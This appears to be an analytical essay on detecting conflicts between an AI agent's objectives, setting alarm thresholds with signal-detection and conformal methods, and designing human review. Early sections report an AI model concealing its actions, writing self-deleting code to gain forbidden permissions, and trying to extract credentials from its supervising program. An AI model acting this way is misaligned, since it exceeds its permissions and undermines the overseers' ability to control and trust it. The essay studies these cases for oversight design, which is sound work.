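The second hypothesis can explain both findings. People associate running out of legitimate options with desperation, and an agent in that situation may cheat. They associate having a clear path and the right tools with confidence, and an agent in that situation may delete something too quickly. Peiris also points to an episode in which Mythos Preview tried to prove an unprovable inequality. "Desperate" activity fell when the model settled on a trivial special case, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" activity rose as it presented an incorrect proof. The signals followed whether the model had a way forward, regardless of whether its answer was correct.

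Peiris is less convincing in arguing that if desperation caused cheating, steering towards it should have made the model sound desperate. An internal state could affect a decision without affecting the text's tone. Peiris also writes that this steering changed the output's tone but not the outcome, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues found that it greatly increased cheating, sometimes with no change in tone.

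Peiris proposes a direct test using two episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. In one, it wrote self-deleting code that gave it forbidden permissions. Anthropic reported that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active in these episodes, but did not report the emotion vectors. A monitor based on emotions would miss this kind of behaviour if the vectors stayed flat while the concealment features were active, but would have a better chance of detecting it if they changed along with those features.

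Neither hypothesis requires internal conflict. An agent with high "desperate" activity could have components that all favour cheating. Emotion vectors may be useful warnings of danger, but a strong emotional signal does not show that two evaluations conflict.

### Opposing pressures on one action

One episode in the Mythos Preview card comes closer to a conflict between sub-objectives. A user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign. When it reported this, the user replied that the model had managed to do it before. The model then searched the system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

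Anthropic found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active during the search, along with features for persisting after failure and trying a fallback method. Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk. If so, one process supported the search and another opposed it, much as in Byrnes's trolley example.

A feature that represents risk doesn't necessarily oppose the risky action. Anthropic tested this by steering the "unsafe and risky code" feature in the same episode. Strengthening it reduced the search, because the model more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. Weakening it also reduced the search, and the model pursued the task by ordinary means. If the feature were simply an objection, weakening it should have made the search more likely. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature carries both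 the idea of the unsafe action and a negative association with it. An engineer who used this feature as the harm component of a conflict score would get a high value both when the agent was about to search for the credentials and when it was about to refuse.

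## Setting the threshold

Scores for harmless and dangerous actions will overlap, as they would for a detector that used Mythos Preview's risk feature. Engineers must therefore decide how many harmless actions to interrupt to catch one dangerous one. The theory for this decision applies to any score that rises with the probability of danger. The evidence for it comes from medicine, computer security and robots with ambiguous instructions, not from conflicts between objectives.

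### One threshold, two error rates

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, use glaucoma, an eye disease that often involves high eye pressure, to illustrate the problem. In their example, normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and eyes with glaucoma have pressures from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who lowers the cutoff for diagnosis within that range will find more glaucoma but will also flag more healthy patients.

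Conflict scores would work the same way. Suppose harmless actions average 0.20, dangerous actions average 0.49, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Threshold | Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 99% | 27% |
| 0.36 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.46 | 62% | 0.5% |
| 0.56 | 24% | 0.02% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error, missed dangers or false alarms, but increases the other. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of dangers caught against the share of harmless actions flagged at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along this curve, so catching more dangers without more false alarms requires a better score, which raises the whole curve.

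The area under the curve (AUC) is about 98%, close to the best AUC that Tang and colleagues got with their probe of factual contradictions. If dangerous actions are rare, most of this detector's alarms can still be false, because the AUC doesn't depend on how common those actions are.

### The cost rule

To choose a point on the curve, engineers can compare the expected costs of pausing and acting. Let *p* be the probability that an action is dangerous, C_false the cost of pausing for a harmless action, and C_miss the cost of letting a dangerous one go ahead. Pausing costs (1 − p)C_false on average and acting costs pC_miss, so pausing is cheaper when

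p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a needless review wastes 10 minutes and a missed danger takes 25 hours, or 1,500 minutes, to repair. The agent should then pause whenever *p* exceeds 10/1,510, or 0.66%, even though most of the actions it pauses for may be harmless. This assumes that a review always stops a dangerous action. If reviewers stopped only half of dangerous actions, a pause would prevent half as much damage, and the threshold would rise to about 1.3%.

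A detector produces a conflict score, not a probability of danger. To get from one to the other, engineers need the base rate *b*, the share of all actions that are dangerous. They also need the likelihood ratio L(s), which is how many times more common a score *s* is among dangerous actions than among harmless ones. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an action is dangerous are its odds before anyone sees the score, b/(1 − b), multiplied by L(s). The cost rule then becomes: pause when

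L(s) > (1 − b)/b × C_false/C_miss

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the costs are as above, the right-hand side is 999/150, or about 6.7. With the bell curves above, the likelihood ratio reaches that value at a conflict score of 0.41, so the best threshold is 0.41. If dangerous actions were ten times as common, the best threshold would fall to about 0.33.

Swets and colleagues credit this formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 while developing signal detection theory for electronic signals. The original also has separate terms for the benefits of correct decisions, which the version above includes in the two costs.

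*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes a closely related rule for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states in general form that the system should abstain when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. The loss from abstaining is the same whether or not the answer would have been right. Under this rule, if every review took 10 minutes, including reviews of dangerous actions, the agent would pause when *p* exceeded 10/1,500, or 0.67%, which is almost the same limit as before.

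Chow's rule also applies to an agent that can refuse as well as ask. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers, where abstaining is one-fifth as bad as a mistake. The system answers only if one answer has a probability above 80%. If wrongly acting and wrongly refusing were equally bad, and asking a person were one-fifth as bad, an agent would therefore act when the probability of danger was below 20%, refuse when it was above 80%, and ask in between.

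Engineers have only estimates of these probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. An engineer who calculated a threshold of 0.41 would therefore need to check it against labelled actions before relying on it.

### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

To see the effect of the base rate, suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. Engineers are choosing between a loose threshold (about 0.36 in the earlier table) that catches 90% of the dangerous actions and a strict one (about 0.46) that catches 60%.

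| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions caught | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| False alarms | about 500 | about 50 |
| Alarms that are correct | 1.8% | 11% |

Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches 3 more dangers and adds about 450 false alarms, or about 150 for each extra danger caught. The loose threshold is therefore worth using only if missing a danger is worse than doing about 150 needless reviews. The loose threshold's overall average is only 56 false alarms per danger (500 for 9 dangers), but that average includes the 6 dangers that the strict threshold already catches with about 8 false alarms each.

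If one missed danger is exactly as bad as 150 needless reviews, the total harm from either setting is equivalent to about 650 needless reviews. With the bell curves above, a threshold of 0.41 would reduce that to about 500. Engineers who compare only a few settings can therefore miss a much better one between them.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that detects intrusions on a computer network. He imagined a small office whose computers record 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless event in 100,000 would raise about one false alarm a day, and two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be correct.

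Catching fewer intrusions would lower those figures much less. With one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, a fall in the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of correct alarms only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in a detector's performance. He found that several detectors in published tests had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though a few came close to the required rate. The office and its two intrusions a day are assumptions, but the same arithmetic applies to any danger this rare.

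The base rate also depends on which actions the detector checks. If all 10 dangerous actions are among the agent's 500 file deletions, engineers could have the detector skip the other 9,500 actions, such as file reads. With the same error rates, the loose threshold would still catch 9 dangerous actions but raise only about 25 false alarms, so 27% of its alarms would be correct. The false-alarm rate might be higher, though, since harmless deletions probably produce more conflict than file reads do. An agent can also do damage through actions that engineers didn't think to check.

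### Costs, budgets and labelled cases

Engineers can set a threshold by stating how harmful each kind of error would be, by fixing how many actions people will review, or by testing the detector on labelled cases.

Franc and colleagues proved that several versions of this choice have the same best strategy, which is to rank cases by expected loss and abstain above some cutoff. An engineer might set a penalty for abstaining, a maximum average risk for the cases the system handles alone, or a minimum share of cases it must handle alone. For an agent, a review budget of 1% means it must carry out 99% of its actions without review. The versions differ only in where they put the cutoff and what engineers need to know to find it.

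The most direct approach is to state how harmful each kind of error is, but the harms may be in different units. A needless review takes staff time, while a company might lose its records or its customers' trust because of a missed danger. The formula needs only the ratio of the two harms, so engineers could ask how many needless reviews they would accept to stop one more dangerous action. People may still disagree widely about the answer.

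Some methods set a threshold without requiring the engineer to choose a cost ratio, but they can still assume one. In medicine, a common choice is the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which is the share of ill people a test catches plus the share of healthy people it clears, minus 1. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) points out that this index assumes a cost ratio, meaning how many times as bad a missed case is as a false alarm, and that this ratio changes with the base rate. With 10 dangers in 10,000 actions, an engineer who used the index would be treating a missed danger as 999 times as bad as a needless review. With 100 dangers, the ratio would be 99. An engineer who hasn't chosen either ratio has no reason to prefer the resulting threshold.

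A review budget sets the threshold by how many actions staff can check. If they can check 100 of every 10,000, the detector sends them the 1% with the highest conflict scores. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an early version by Pietraszek, which minimises the cost of errors while capping the share of cases the system may decline to classify. ThriftyDAgger sets a similar budget, with a target of 1% of time steps for each trigger.

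With the bell curves above, a budget of 100 reviews puts the threshold at about 0.44 and catches about 7 of the 10 dangers. Doubling the budget catches only about one more. A budget also implies how many needless reviews a company will accept to catch one more danger. At the 100-review threshold, that number is about 70, because lowering the threshold slightly would add about 70 needless reviews for each additional danger caught. A company that believes a missed danger is as bad as 1,000 reviews is therefore hiring too few reviewers.

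A live detector can't wait until the end of the day to find the top 1% of scores, because the agent needs an answer before each action. Engineers would have to set the threshold from recent scores and adjust it as the work changes. The review budget also stays the same no matter how many actions are dangerous. On a day with no dangerous actions, people would review 100 harmless ones. If a fault made 300 actions dangerous, at least 200 of them would go ahead without review.

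### Calibrating a robot's questions

Engineers can use labelled cases to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) describes KnowNo, the best-known example for agents that use language models. The robot follows instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave," which is ambiguous if there is both a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

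KnowNo has a language model propose four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds option E, "an option not listed here." The model then chooses a letter, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score. Scoring letters avoids a problem with scoring whole sentences, whose probabilities depend heavily on their length.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method for turning a model's scores into sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. It takes four steps:

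1. Collect *N* example situations and label the correct option in each. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. For each example, subtract the correct option's score from 1. A high result means that the model gave the right answer a low score.
3. Sort these results from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the failure rate the user will accept. Call this value q.
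4. In a new situation, keep every option whose score is at least 1 − q. These options form the prediction set.

If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose. Suppose 400 examples and an ε of 0.15 give a q of 0.80, so an option needs a score of at least 0.20 to be in the set. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both are in the set and the robot asks. If they score 0.90 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl is in the set and the robot uses it.

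If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its result is equally likely to take any of the 401 places when all the results are ranked from lowest to highest. With an ε of 0.15, q is the 341st lowest of the 400 example results, so the chance that the new result is no higher than q is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. Whenever it is no higher, the set contains the correct option. This guarantees that the robot will choose the right step at least 85% of the time, provided the person always chooses correctly.

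This argument holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate. Ren and colleagues replaced their main model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E. KnowNo still met its 85% target, but the share of cases needing help rose from 67% to 86%. Other methods can fail when the scores are poor. One alternative ran the model with 20 different prompts and counted its answers. Sometimes none of those answers was the correct option, so lowering the threshold could not help.

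In tests on real robots, correct planning depended heavily on human help. A robot arm sorting toy food over several steps had a target of 75% correct plans. It planned correctly in 76% of trials, compared with 41% when it never asked for help, but it asked at least once in 92% of trials. A baseline that collected options until their total score reached a limit needed help in every trial to plan equally well. A mobile robot using KnowNo in an office kitchen planned correctly 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the step it chooses.

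For tasks with several steps, the examples have to be whole sequences, because what the robot does at one step affects what it sees at the next. Ren and colleagues gave each sequence the lowest score among its correct steps and calculated one threshold from those scores, so the guarantee covers the whole task. Labelling 400 examples took about 4 hours for multi-step tasks and 1.5 hours for single steps.

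The main assumption is that new situations resemble the calibration examples. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that this is less plausible when an agent acts over a sequence of steps. It also describes the guarantee as marginal, meaning it holds on average over all cases, not for each kind of case. If metal bowls made up 10% of cases, a robot could fail with all of them and still meet an 85% target. This is a serious gap for a safety detector, since a good average may hide failures in the dangerous cases.

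KnowNo's scores estimate which option the user wants, not how much the agent's parts disagree. Several options can stay in the set because the instruction was vague. If the model gave a high score to the option of putting the metal bowl in the microwave, the robot would not ask, even if a separate harm component rated that option as very harmful.

Later work mostly aims to reduce the number of questions the robot asks or to extend the guarantee to other tasks. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model further to produce smaller prediction sets, and reports that the robot asks for help less often than with earlier methods. Even with this training, the guarantee still depends on suitable calibration examples. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) applies conformal prediction to translating instructions into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and in what order. The 2026 survey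 also describes a method for web agents that combines uncertainty about each step with uncertainty about the whole task. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) presents KnowNo as a way to limit risk where no reliable check on individual actions exists.

### Thresholds that vary with the stakes

A conflict score ranks actions by disagreement. The proof by Franc and colleagues requires a ranking by expected loss, which also depends on how much damage an action could do. A mild conflict over destroying the only copy of a company's records may deserve a pause more than a strong conflict over renaming a file. Engineers can correct for this by setting a separate threshold for each kind of action.

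Reversibility matters because it changes how much harm a missed dangerous action does. Suppose that in all three categories a needless review still takes 10 minutes, one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the bell curves above apply.

| Action | Cost of a missed danger | Pause if the probability of danger exceeds | Conflict threshold | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a folder to the recycle bin | 20 minutes | 33% | 0.56 | 0.02% |
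| Delete a folder that has a backup | 5 hours | 3.2% | 0.47 | 0.4% |
| Delete the only copy of a folder | 1,000 hours | 0.017% | 0.28 | 20% |

The agent can move folders to the recycle bin almost without interruption, but it has to stop for about one in five harmless deletions of a sole copy. That may be acceptable if such deletions are rare. A single threshold of 0.47 for all three would let through about 42% of the dangerous deletions in the last row.

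A mistaken action can do harm even if it is reversible. A deleted folder can be recovered only until someone empties the recycle bin, and people may make decisions without the missing files before anyone notices. The estimated harm from a missed danger therefore has to include the damage done before discovery as well as the work of undoing the action. The threshold also depends on classifying each action correctly as reversible or irreversible. If the detector relies on an agent's mistaken report that a backup exists, it will apply the higher threshold to an irreversible deletion, so the check for a backup should be independent of the agent.

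Medicine offers a precedent for setting thresholds according to the consequences of errors. Swets and colleagues describe breast-cancer screening in which doctors might order further tests when the probability of cancer exceeds 5%. In their illustration, this threshold finds 80% of cancers and sends 20% of healthy women for tests. Lowering it to 2% finds 95% of cancers but sends 50% of healthy women for tests. They also note that a less invasive needle biopsy made false alarms less harmful, so doctors may since have lowered their thresholds. Similarly, a detector's threshold should be lower when an agent's actions can be reviewed more quickly.

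A detector can use several thresholds at once, with each higher threshold triggering a stronger response. For example, an agent might log a moderate conflict and stop only for a severe one.

### Rare dangers without labelled examples

Conformal calibration could in principle limit how often a detector misses dangerous actions. Engineers would collect examples of dangerous actions, compute their conflict scores, and set the threshold just below the lowest score. With *n* examples, a new dangerous action of the same kind has at most a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring lower than all of them.

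Keeping the average miss rate at or below 10% therefore requires 9 dangerous examples. Keeping it at or below 1% requires 99, and 0.1% requires 999. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, people would have to review about 99,000 actions to find 99 examples. Small samples are also unreliable. With 9 examples, there is a 13% chance that the true miss rate is above 20%. A single dangerous action on which the components barely disagreed would push the threshold close to zero, so the detector would flag nearly everything.

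Harmless examples are plentiful, so engineers can measure the false-alarm rate accurately. But a developer could truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate of 0.5% without knowing whether the detector catches 6% or 60% of dangers.

Records from a working detector don't easily fill the gap, because people mostly review the actions it flags. Swets and colleagues warn against letting the test under evaluation influence the labels. They also note that a sample limited to cases confirmed by surgery will tend to contain advanced and therefore easier cases. An agent's known failures may be similarly unrepresentative, since people notice a deleted database sooner than a subtly altered one. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged actions would avoid this bias but would find very few dangers. In the earlier example, the strict threshold misses 4 dangers among about 9,940 unflagged actions, so a sample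 of 1,000 would contain 0.4 of them on average.

Engineers could instead stage dangerous situations, as Anthropic did with its blackmail scenario, and calibrate the detector on those. This would produce as many examples as they wanted, but the guarantee would cover only new dangers that resemble the staged ones. In computer security tests run for the US military research agency DARPA, which Axelsson reviewed, detectors caught far fewer attacks of new kinds than of familiar ones. Their false-alarm rates did not rise to match, probably because the harmless traffic had not changed, so a team watching only false alarms would have missed the problem.

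## What to do when the detector fires

The agent needs a rule for how to respond when a conflict score passes the threshold. Responses range from logging the event to shutting down the agent. Stronger responses can prevent more damage, but they delay more useful work.

### From a log entry to a halt

The mildest response is to record the conflict and let the agent continue. Logging can't prevent harm, so it suits only actions that someone can undo. Moving a folder to the recycle bin would qualify if someone reads the log before the bin is emptied.

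The agent could also deliberate for longer, as Soar does at an impasse. For example, the disk-space agent might check whether the old backups are the only copy. If they are, the conflict remains, because deleting them would still free space and destroy data.

Deliberation also needs a limit. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks information and can either search again or ask a busy person. Once the agent has no other work to do, its best policy depends on two thresholds for the number of failed searches. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. The model does not cover conflicts between objectives.

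A third response is to choose a milder action, such as compressing the backups. The detector should score the replacement too, and engineers should watch for mild steps that add up to the original action, such as moving a folder to the recycle bin and then emptying the bin.

Asking a person interrupts the work more. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* distinguishes clarification, in which the agent gets information and stays in control, from deferral, in which a person takes over the decision. Clarification may be enough when the agent is confused, but resolving a conflict often requires someone to decide which objective matters more. Deferral helps most before the agent commits to an action, because a person can undo less once side effects have accumulated.

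The right response also depends on the problem. According to *AgentAbstain* (2026), an agent should ask about an ambiguous request, seek confirmation of a risky one, and refuse a contradictory one and explain why. Its example of a contradiction is a request to travel to Paris on a flight that departs from Paris. *AgentAbstain* warns against treating every unexpected instruction as a contradiction, because the agent would refuse too often.

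A halt stops everything the agent is doing, including work unrelated to the conflict. Byrnes suggested pausing automatically when an AGI is badly confused about something critical to safety, such as its own programming or its supervisor's corrections. Engineers could reserve halts for conflicts about these subjects, because the agent's other decisions may then be unreliable too.

### The veto rule and its alternatives

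In 2020, Byrnes's first suggestion was to build caution into the way an agent combines its evaluations, so that conflicted plans never look attractive. He described a range of rules. At the cautious end, a plan's score is its lowest rating. In the middle it is the mean, and at the other end it is the highest rating. For the disk-space agent, the rules give these scores:

| Action | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
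|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old backups | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Ask for more space | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The minimum is a veto rule, because one bad rating can block a plan. Under it the agent asks for space, while under the other two it deletes the backups. Engineers could also choose a rule in between, such as

score = w × minimum + (1 − w) × mean

where *w* is the weight on the worst rating. Deletion then scores 0.4 − 0.9w and asking scores 0.3, so the agent asks if *w* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Such a small weight is enough here because the two means are close.

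A veto rule needs no separate detector or reviewer, but it needs an acceptable default. Suppose the agent can't ask and must either delete the backups or do nothing, which would let the disk fill up. If the task component rates doing nothing at −0.7, deletion's lowest rating is the higher of the two, so the agent deletes the backups anyway. Byrnes therefore wanted doing nothing to be automatically acceptable when every option looks bad. Engineers could exempt doing nothing from the ratings and let the agent act only on plans whose lowest rating is above zero.

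Like spread, the rule then depends on each component's zero point. Adding 1 to both data-safety ratings raises the minimum for deletion to 0.5, and the agent deletes the backups. Vetoes also become more frequent as engineers add components. If each component independently gives a negative rating to 1% of harmless actions by mistake, an agent with 3 components blocks about 3% of them, and an agent with 50 components blocks about 40%.

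Byrnes later suggested diminishing returns for his Thought Assessors' scores, a softer rule than a veto. He thought simply adding up the scores was probably a bad idea, because one enormous score could outweigh terrible scores on all the other safety questions. Diminishing returns would reduce this problem. For example, if no rating could count for more than 0.5, deletion would average about 0.17 and the agent would ask for space.

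A veto also leaves people unaware of the conflict, because the agent drops the plan without alerting anyone. Engineers who want to know what it considered still have to log the ratings.

The nearest deployed equivalent to a veto based on measured conflict is probably the list of hard constraints in Anthropic's guidelines for its model Claude, seven things that Claude should never do, such as seriously helping someone to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude is supposed to use these constraints to filter its possible actions, whereas it weighs costs and benefits in most other decisions. Anthropic accepts that an absolute rule will occasionally be wrong, in return for reliability. But these are written rules, not ratings from separate components, so they are weak evidence about such a veto. The guidelines also say that an unhelpful response is not "an automatically safe choice,"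 which is a reason to doubt that doing nothing is always an acceptable default.

### Committees in which everyone has a veto

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) examines a committee in which every member has a veto. In his example, one member prefers pizza with pepperoni and the other prefers it with mushrooms, and each approves a change only if it doesn't make them worse off. Both would accept a pizza with both toppings. But one blocks a swap from pepperoni to mushroom and the other blocks the reverse, so the committee keeps whichever of those two pizzas it has. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would accept a free swap in either direction.

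Requiring unanimity therefore makes the status quo the default. This protects the disk-space agent's backups while they exist, but it can also leave a mistake in place. If the agent has already deleted the backups, the task component could block their restoration because it would use up space.

Wentworth later concluded that his 2019 argument was wrong, because committee members can gain by trading away their vetoes. In an example from *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and his co-author, David, receive a few random offers to swap their pizza for another. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But Wentworth prefers mushroom to anchovy and David prefers anchovy to pepperoni, so each blocks a swap that the other wants. If they agree in advance to give up those vetoes with suitable probabilities, they will end up with pepperoni more often, mushroom less often and anchovy as often as before, which makes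 both better off. Further agreements of this kind would make the committee act like a single agent with one consistent set of preferences.

The disk-space agent's components can't make agreements, because they only output numbers. But the essay suggests that a designer or training process could adjust preferences in the same way. Engineers who keep training a cautious agent for better overall performance might therefore unintentionally weaken its vetoes. The argument is informal and assumes, among other things, that both people expect the same offers. Both essays are about conflict between objectives, but neither tests an AI system.

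### Suppressing each side in turn

Byrnes's other suggestion in 2020 does use a detector. After an alarm, engineers would take four steps:

1. Pause the agent.
2. Suppress one side of the conflict and inspect the thought that results.
3. Rewind the agent, suppress the other side and inspect the new thought.
4. Choose the better thought and reinforce it with a strong update to the agent's reward predictions.

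Engineers could do most of this with an agent that has separate value functions. If they switch off the disk-space agent's data-safety component, deletion's mean score rises to 0.85 and the agent plans to delete the backups. If they switch off the other two components instead, deletion scores −0.5 and the agent plans to ask for space. A person could then compare the two plans.

Pausing and rewinding a language model are also easy. Engineers can save the text and restart the model from any point in it, as Anthropic did when it resumed coding sessions from just before a destructive action. But rewinding the model doesn't undo anything it has already done to a server.

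Engineers can suppress a chosen direction in a model, but the effect is unreliable, so they may not know whether they have removed one side of a conflict. Suppressing deontology in Vicuna-7B and weakening Mythos Preview's feature for risky code both had the opposite of the expected effect.

When the detector fires, current tools can only partly show what the agent is thinking. People can read what the agent writes, but the text may omit what drives its decision, and activation oracles can invent details.

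Reinforcing the chosen thought is probably the hardest step to control. Byrnes imagined changing the stored reward prediction for a particular thought. A language model doesn't store a separate prediction for each thought, so developers would have to train it further on the preferred response, which could also change its behaviour in other situations. A successful update would also remove the conflict, so if the reviewer had chosen badly, the agent would repeat the mistake without triggering the detector.

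### Byrnes's later options

In his later writing, Byrnes described three ways to handle an edge case and found problems with each. One is to force the plan's value to be negative whenever the detector fires, so that the AGI drops the plan. This could paralyse the AGI, since every plan may seem too risky. Byrnes didn't consider occasional paralysis dangerous unless people had put the AGI in charge of an emergency, such as a burning aeroplane. An AGI that was only sometimes paralysed could still do useful work, such as designing a safer successor. But if the AGI was constantly paralysed and programmers reduced its caution to fix this, the remaining caution might not be enough.

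Another option is to shut the AGI down and print its activations and its evaluators' outputs. Programmers would then work out what it was thinking about and assign the plan a value that overrides the AGI's own. Byrnes thought this unrealistic, mainly because interpretability tools probably won't be good enough. When an image classifier is unsure, a person can look at the image, but an AGI's plan may be far harder to display. People explain difficult ideas by working out what the listener understands and choosing words to suit, which a simple monitoring program can't do.

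The remaining option is to build an AGI that wants to ask. It could use all its abilities to recognise edge cases, explain them, and learn when people want to be consulted. Byrnes objects that people would lose the protection the detector was meant to give them if the AGI's motivation was misdirected, because the decision to ask would depend on that same motivation. An AGI with the wrong goals might not ask, or might ask a leading question. Even an AGI that sincerely wanted to ask would have to decide what asking meant if its supervisor was drunk, confused or dead, and nothing outside its motivation would correct a wrong decision.

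Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Paul Christiano argued in 2017 that an AI that wants to be helpful would also want to keep correcting its own preferences in ways people would like. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that powerful AIs will care about outcomes in a way that seems incompatible with accepting correction. Byrnes finds neither argument convincing but leans towards pessimism.

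*The Oversight Game* (2025) applies a version of this option to current language models. It prompts an agent to ask if the task is ambiguous, the action could be risky or irreversible, or the agent is unsure what the user meant. Byrnes's objection applies here too, because the agent itself judges whether these conditions are met. A separate detector would still be useful because it could force a question when the agent chose not to ask.

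### Conflicts between orders and rules

Sometimes nobody can answer in time, and the agent has to settle a conflict itself. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2025) analyses what this would require. It covers conflicts between orders, laws and norms, not between components inside an agent. These two kinds of conflict would often coincide in an agent with a separate component for each rule.

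Their procedure has five steps:

1. Recognise that the conflict is new, before acting on an existing policy.
2. Identify the type of conflict. For example, two rules may contradict each other, or they may compete for limited time or fuel.
3. Look for information about the situation that might be relevant.
4. Propose courses of action, evaluate them and choose one.
5. Carry it out and monitor whether it resolves the conflict.

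Jones and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of an autonomous naval ship with urgent orders to return to base. When the ship is 20 nautical miles from port, it discovers that a sailor fell overboard somewhere between 5 and 15 miles back. It has enough fuel to go back about 10 miles. Under a rule that weighed the rescue against the order to return, the ship sometimes headed for port after it had spotted the sailor, which breaks a norm that rescue becomes a duty once the victim is found. Under a better rule, the ship headed for port when fuel ran low only if it had not yet spotted the sailor. This rule achieved nearly the same balance of rescues and safe returns.

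In another scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the naval ship can reach only one. Ranking its duties doesn't help, because all four conflicts involve the same duty. The agent does better by estimating how much ransom each choice would avoid. In a variation, some of the merchant ships have new water cannons and can defend themselves. In a third scenario, the agent has to stop a pirate attack and inspect an unidentified drifting object. It sends a small drone to mark the object with a beacon and goes after the pirates, so it can probably do both.

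From these examples, Jones and colleagues identified seven kinds of knowledge:

| The agent must know | Example |
|---|---|
| Different ways to interpret a rule | It can treat stopping pirates as a duty or compare the losses it would prevent |
| How preferences depend on the situation | Rescue takes priority once the ship has spotted the sailor |
| What its actions can achieve outside their usual use | A drone for tracking lifeboats can mark a drifting object |
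| How the situation has changed | Some merchant ships now have water cannons |
| How reliable its information is | A memo from command deserves more trust than a social media post |
| What type of conflict it faces | The four attacks involve the same duty |
| Whether a response would help | Marking the object frees the ship to stop the pirates |

Jones and colleagues didn't ask people what they would want the ship to do, and they assumed that the agent could find the knowledge it needed. They reviewed ten earlier approaches and found that none covered all seven kinds. They acknowledged that evaluating more information takes time, which the agent may not have. Their procedure is a useful list of requirements, but engineers can't yet attach it to a detector and use it as is.

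### What a reviewer needs to see

When a person makes the decision, they need more than a conflict score, because a score of 1.4 contains no information about the backups. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a review in which the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and then continues accordingly.

*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system for long scientific projects in which each question comes with a set of labelled choices, a recommendation and the facts behind it. The system computes an identifier from the decision, the type of question and the choices, and rejects an answer whose identifier doesn't match. An approval for one set of choices therefore can't authorise a different set. But the identifier doesn't depend on the facts, so an approval stays valid even if they change. For example, a reviewer could approve deleting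 a folder because another copy exists, and that copy could be lost before the agent acts. The agent should therefore check the most important facts again just before it acts.

For an internal conflict, a reviewer would need to see at least:

- the exact action, including which files it affects and who uses them
- how each component rates the action and the main alternative, as in the bar charts by Juozapaitis and colleagues
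- the facts behind the strongest objection, such as when someone last tested another copy
- whether anyone can undo the action, and for how long
- any milder alternatives, and what the agent will do if nobody replies

A recommendation saves time, but reviewers may accept it without checking. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which sorts an agent's actions into ones to execute, ask about or refuse, cites research showing that frequent confirmation prompts make people rely too heavily on automation. Engineers could show the evidence before the recommendation, though this would need testing. They should also take the ratings and key facts directly from the system, because if the agent wrote the whole summary, a misdirected motivation could influence what the reviewer sees.

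### When stopping is dangerous

Waiting for a reviewer can also cause harm. Jones and colleagues list doing nothing as an undesirable outcome in the pirate scenario. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had delayed emergency braking for a second after detecting the danger.

When many machines ask for help at once, staff may not be able to keep up. This happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's robotaxis treat unpowered traffic lights as four-way stops, but occasionally request confirmation before they proceed. The cars passed more than 7,000 such lights on the Saturday of the power cut. Requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the delays added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that in an earthquake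 or fire, hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency services. Stanford CIS pointed out that some cars were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

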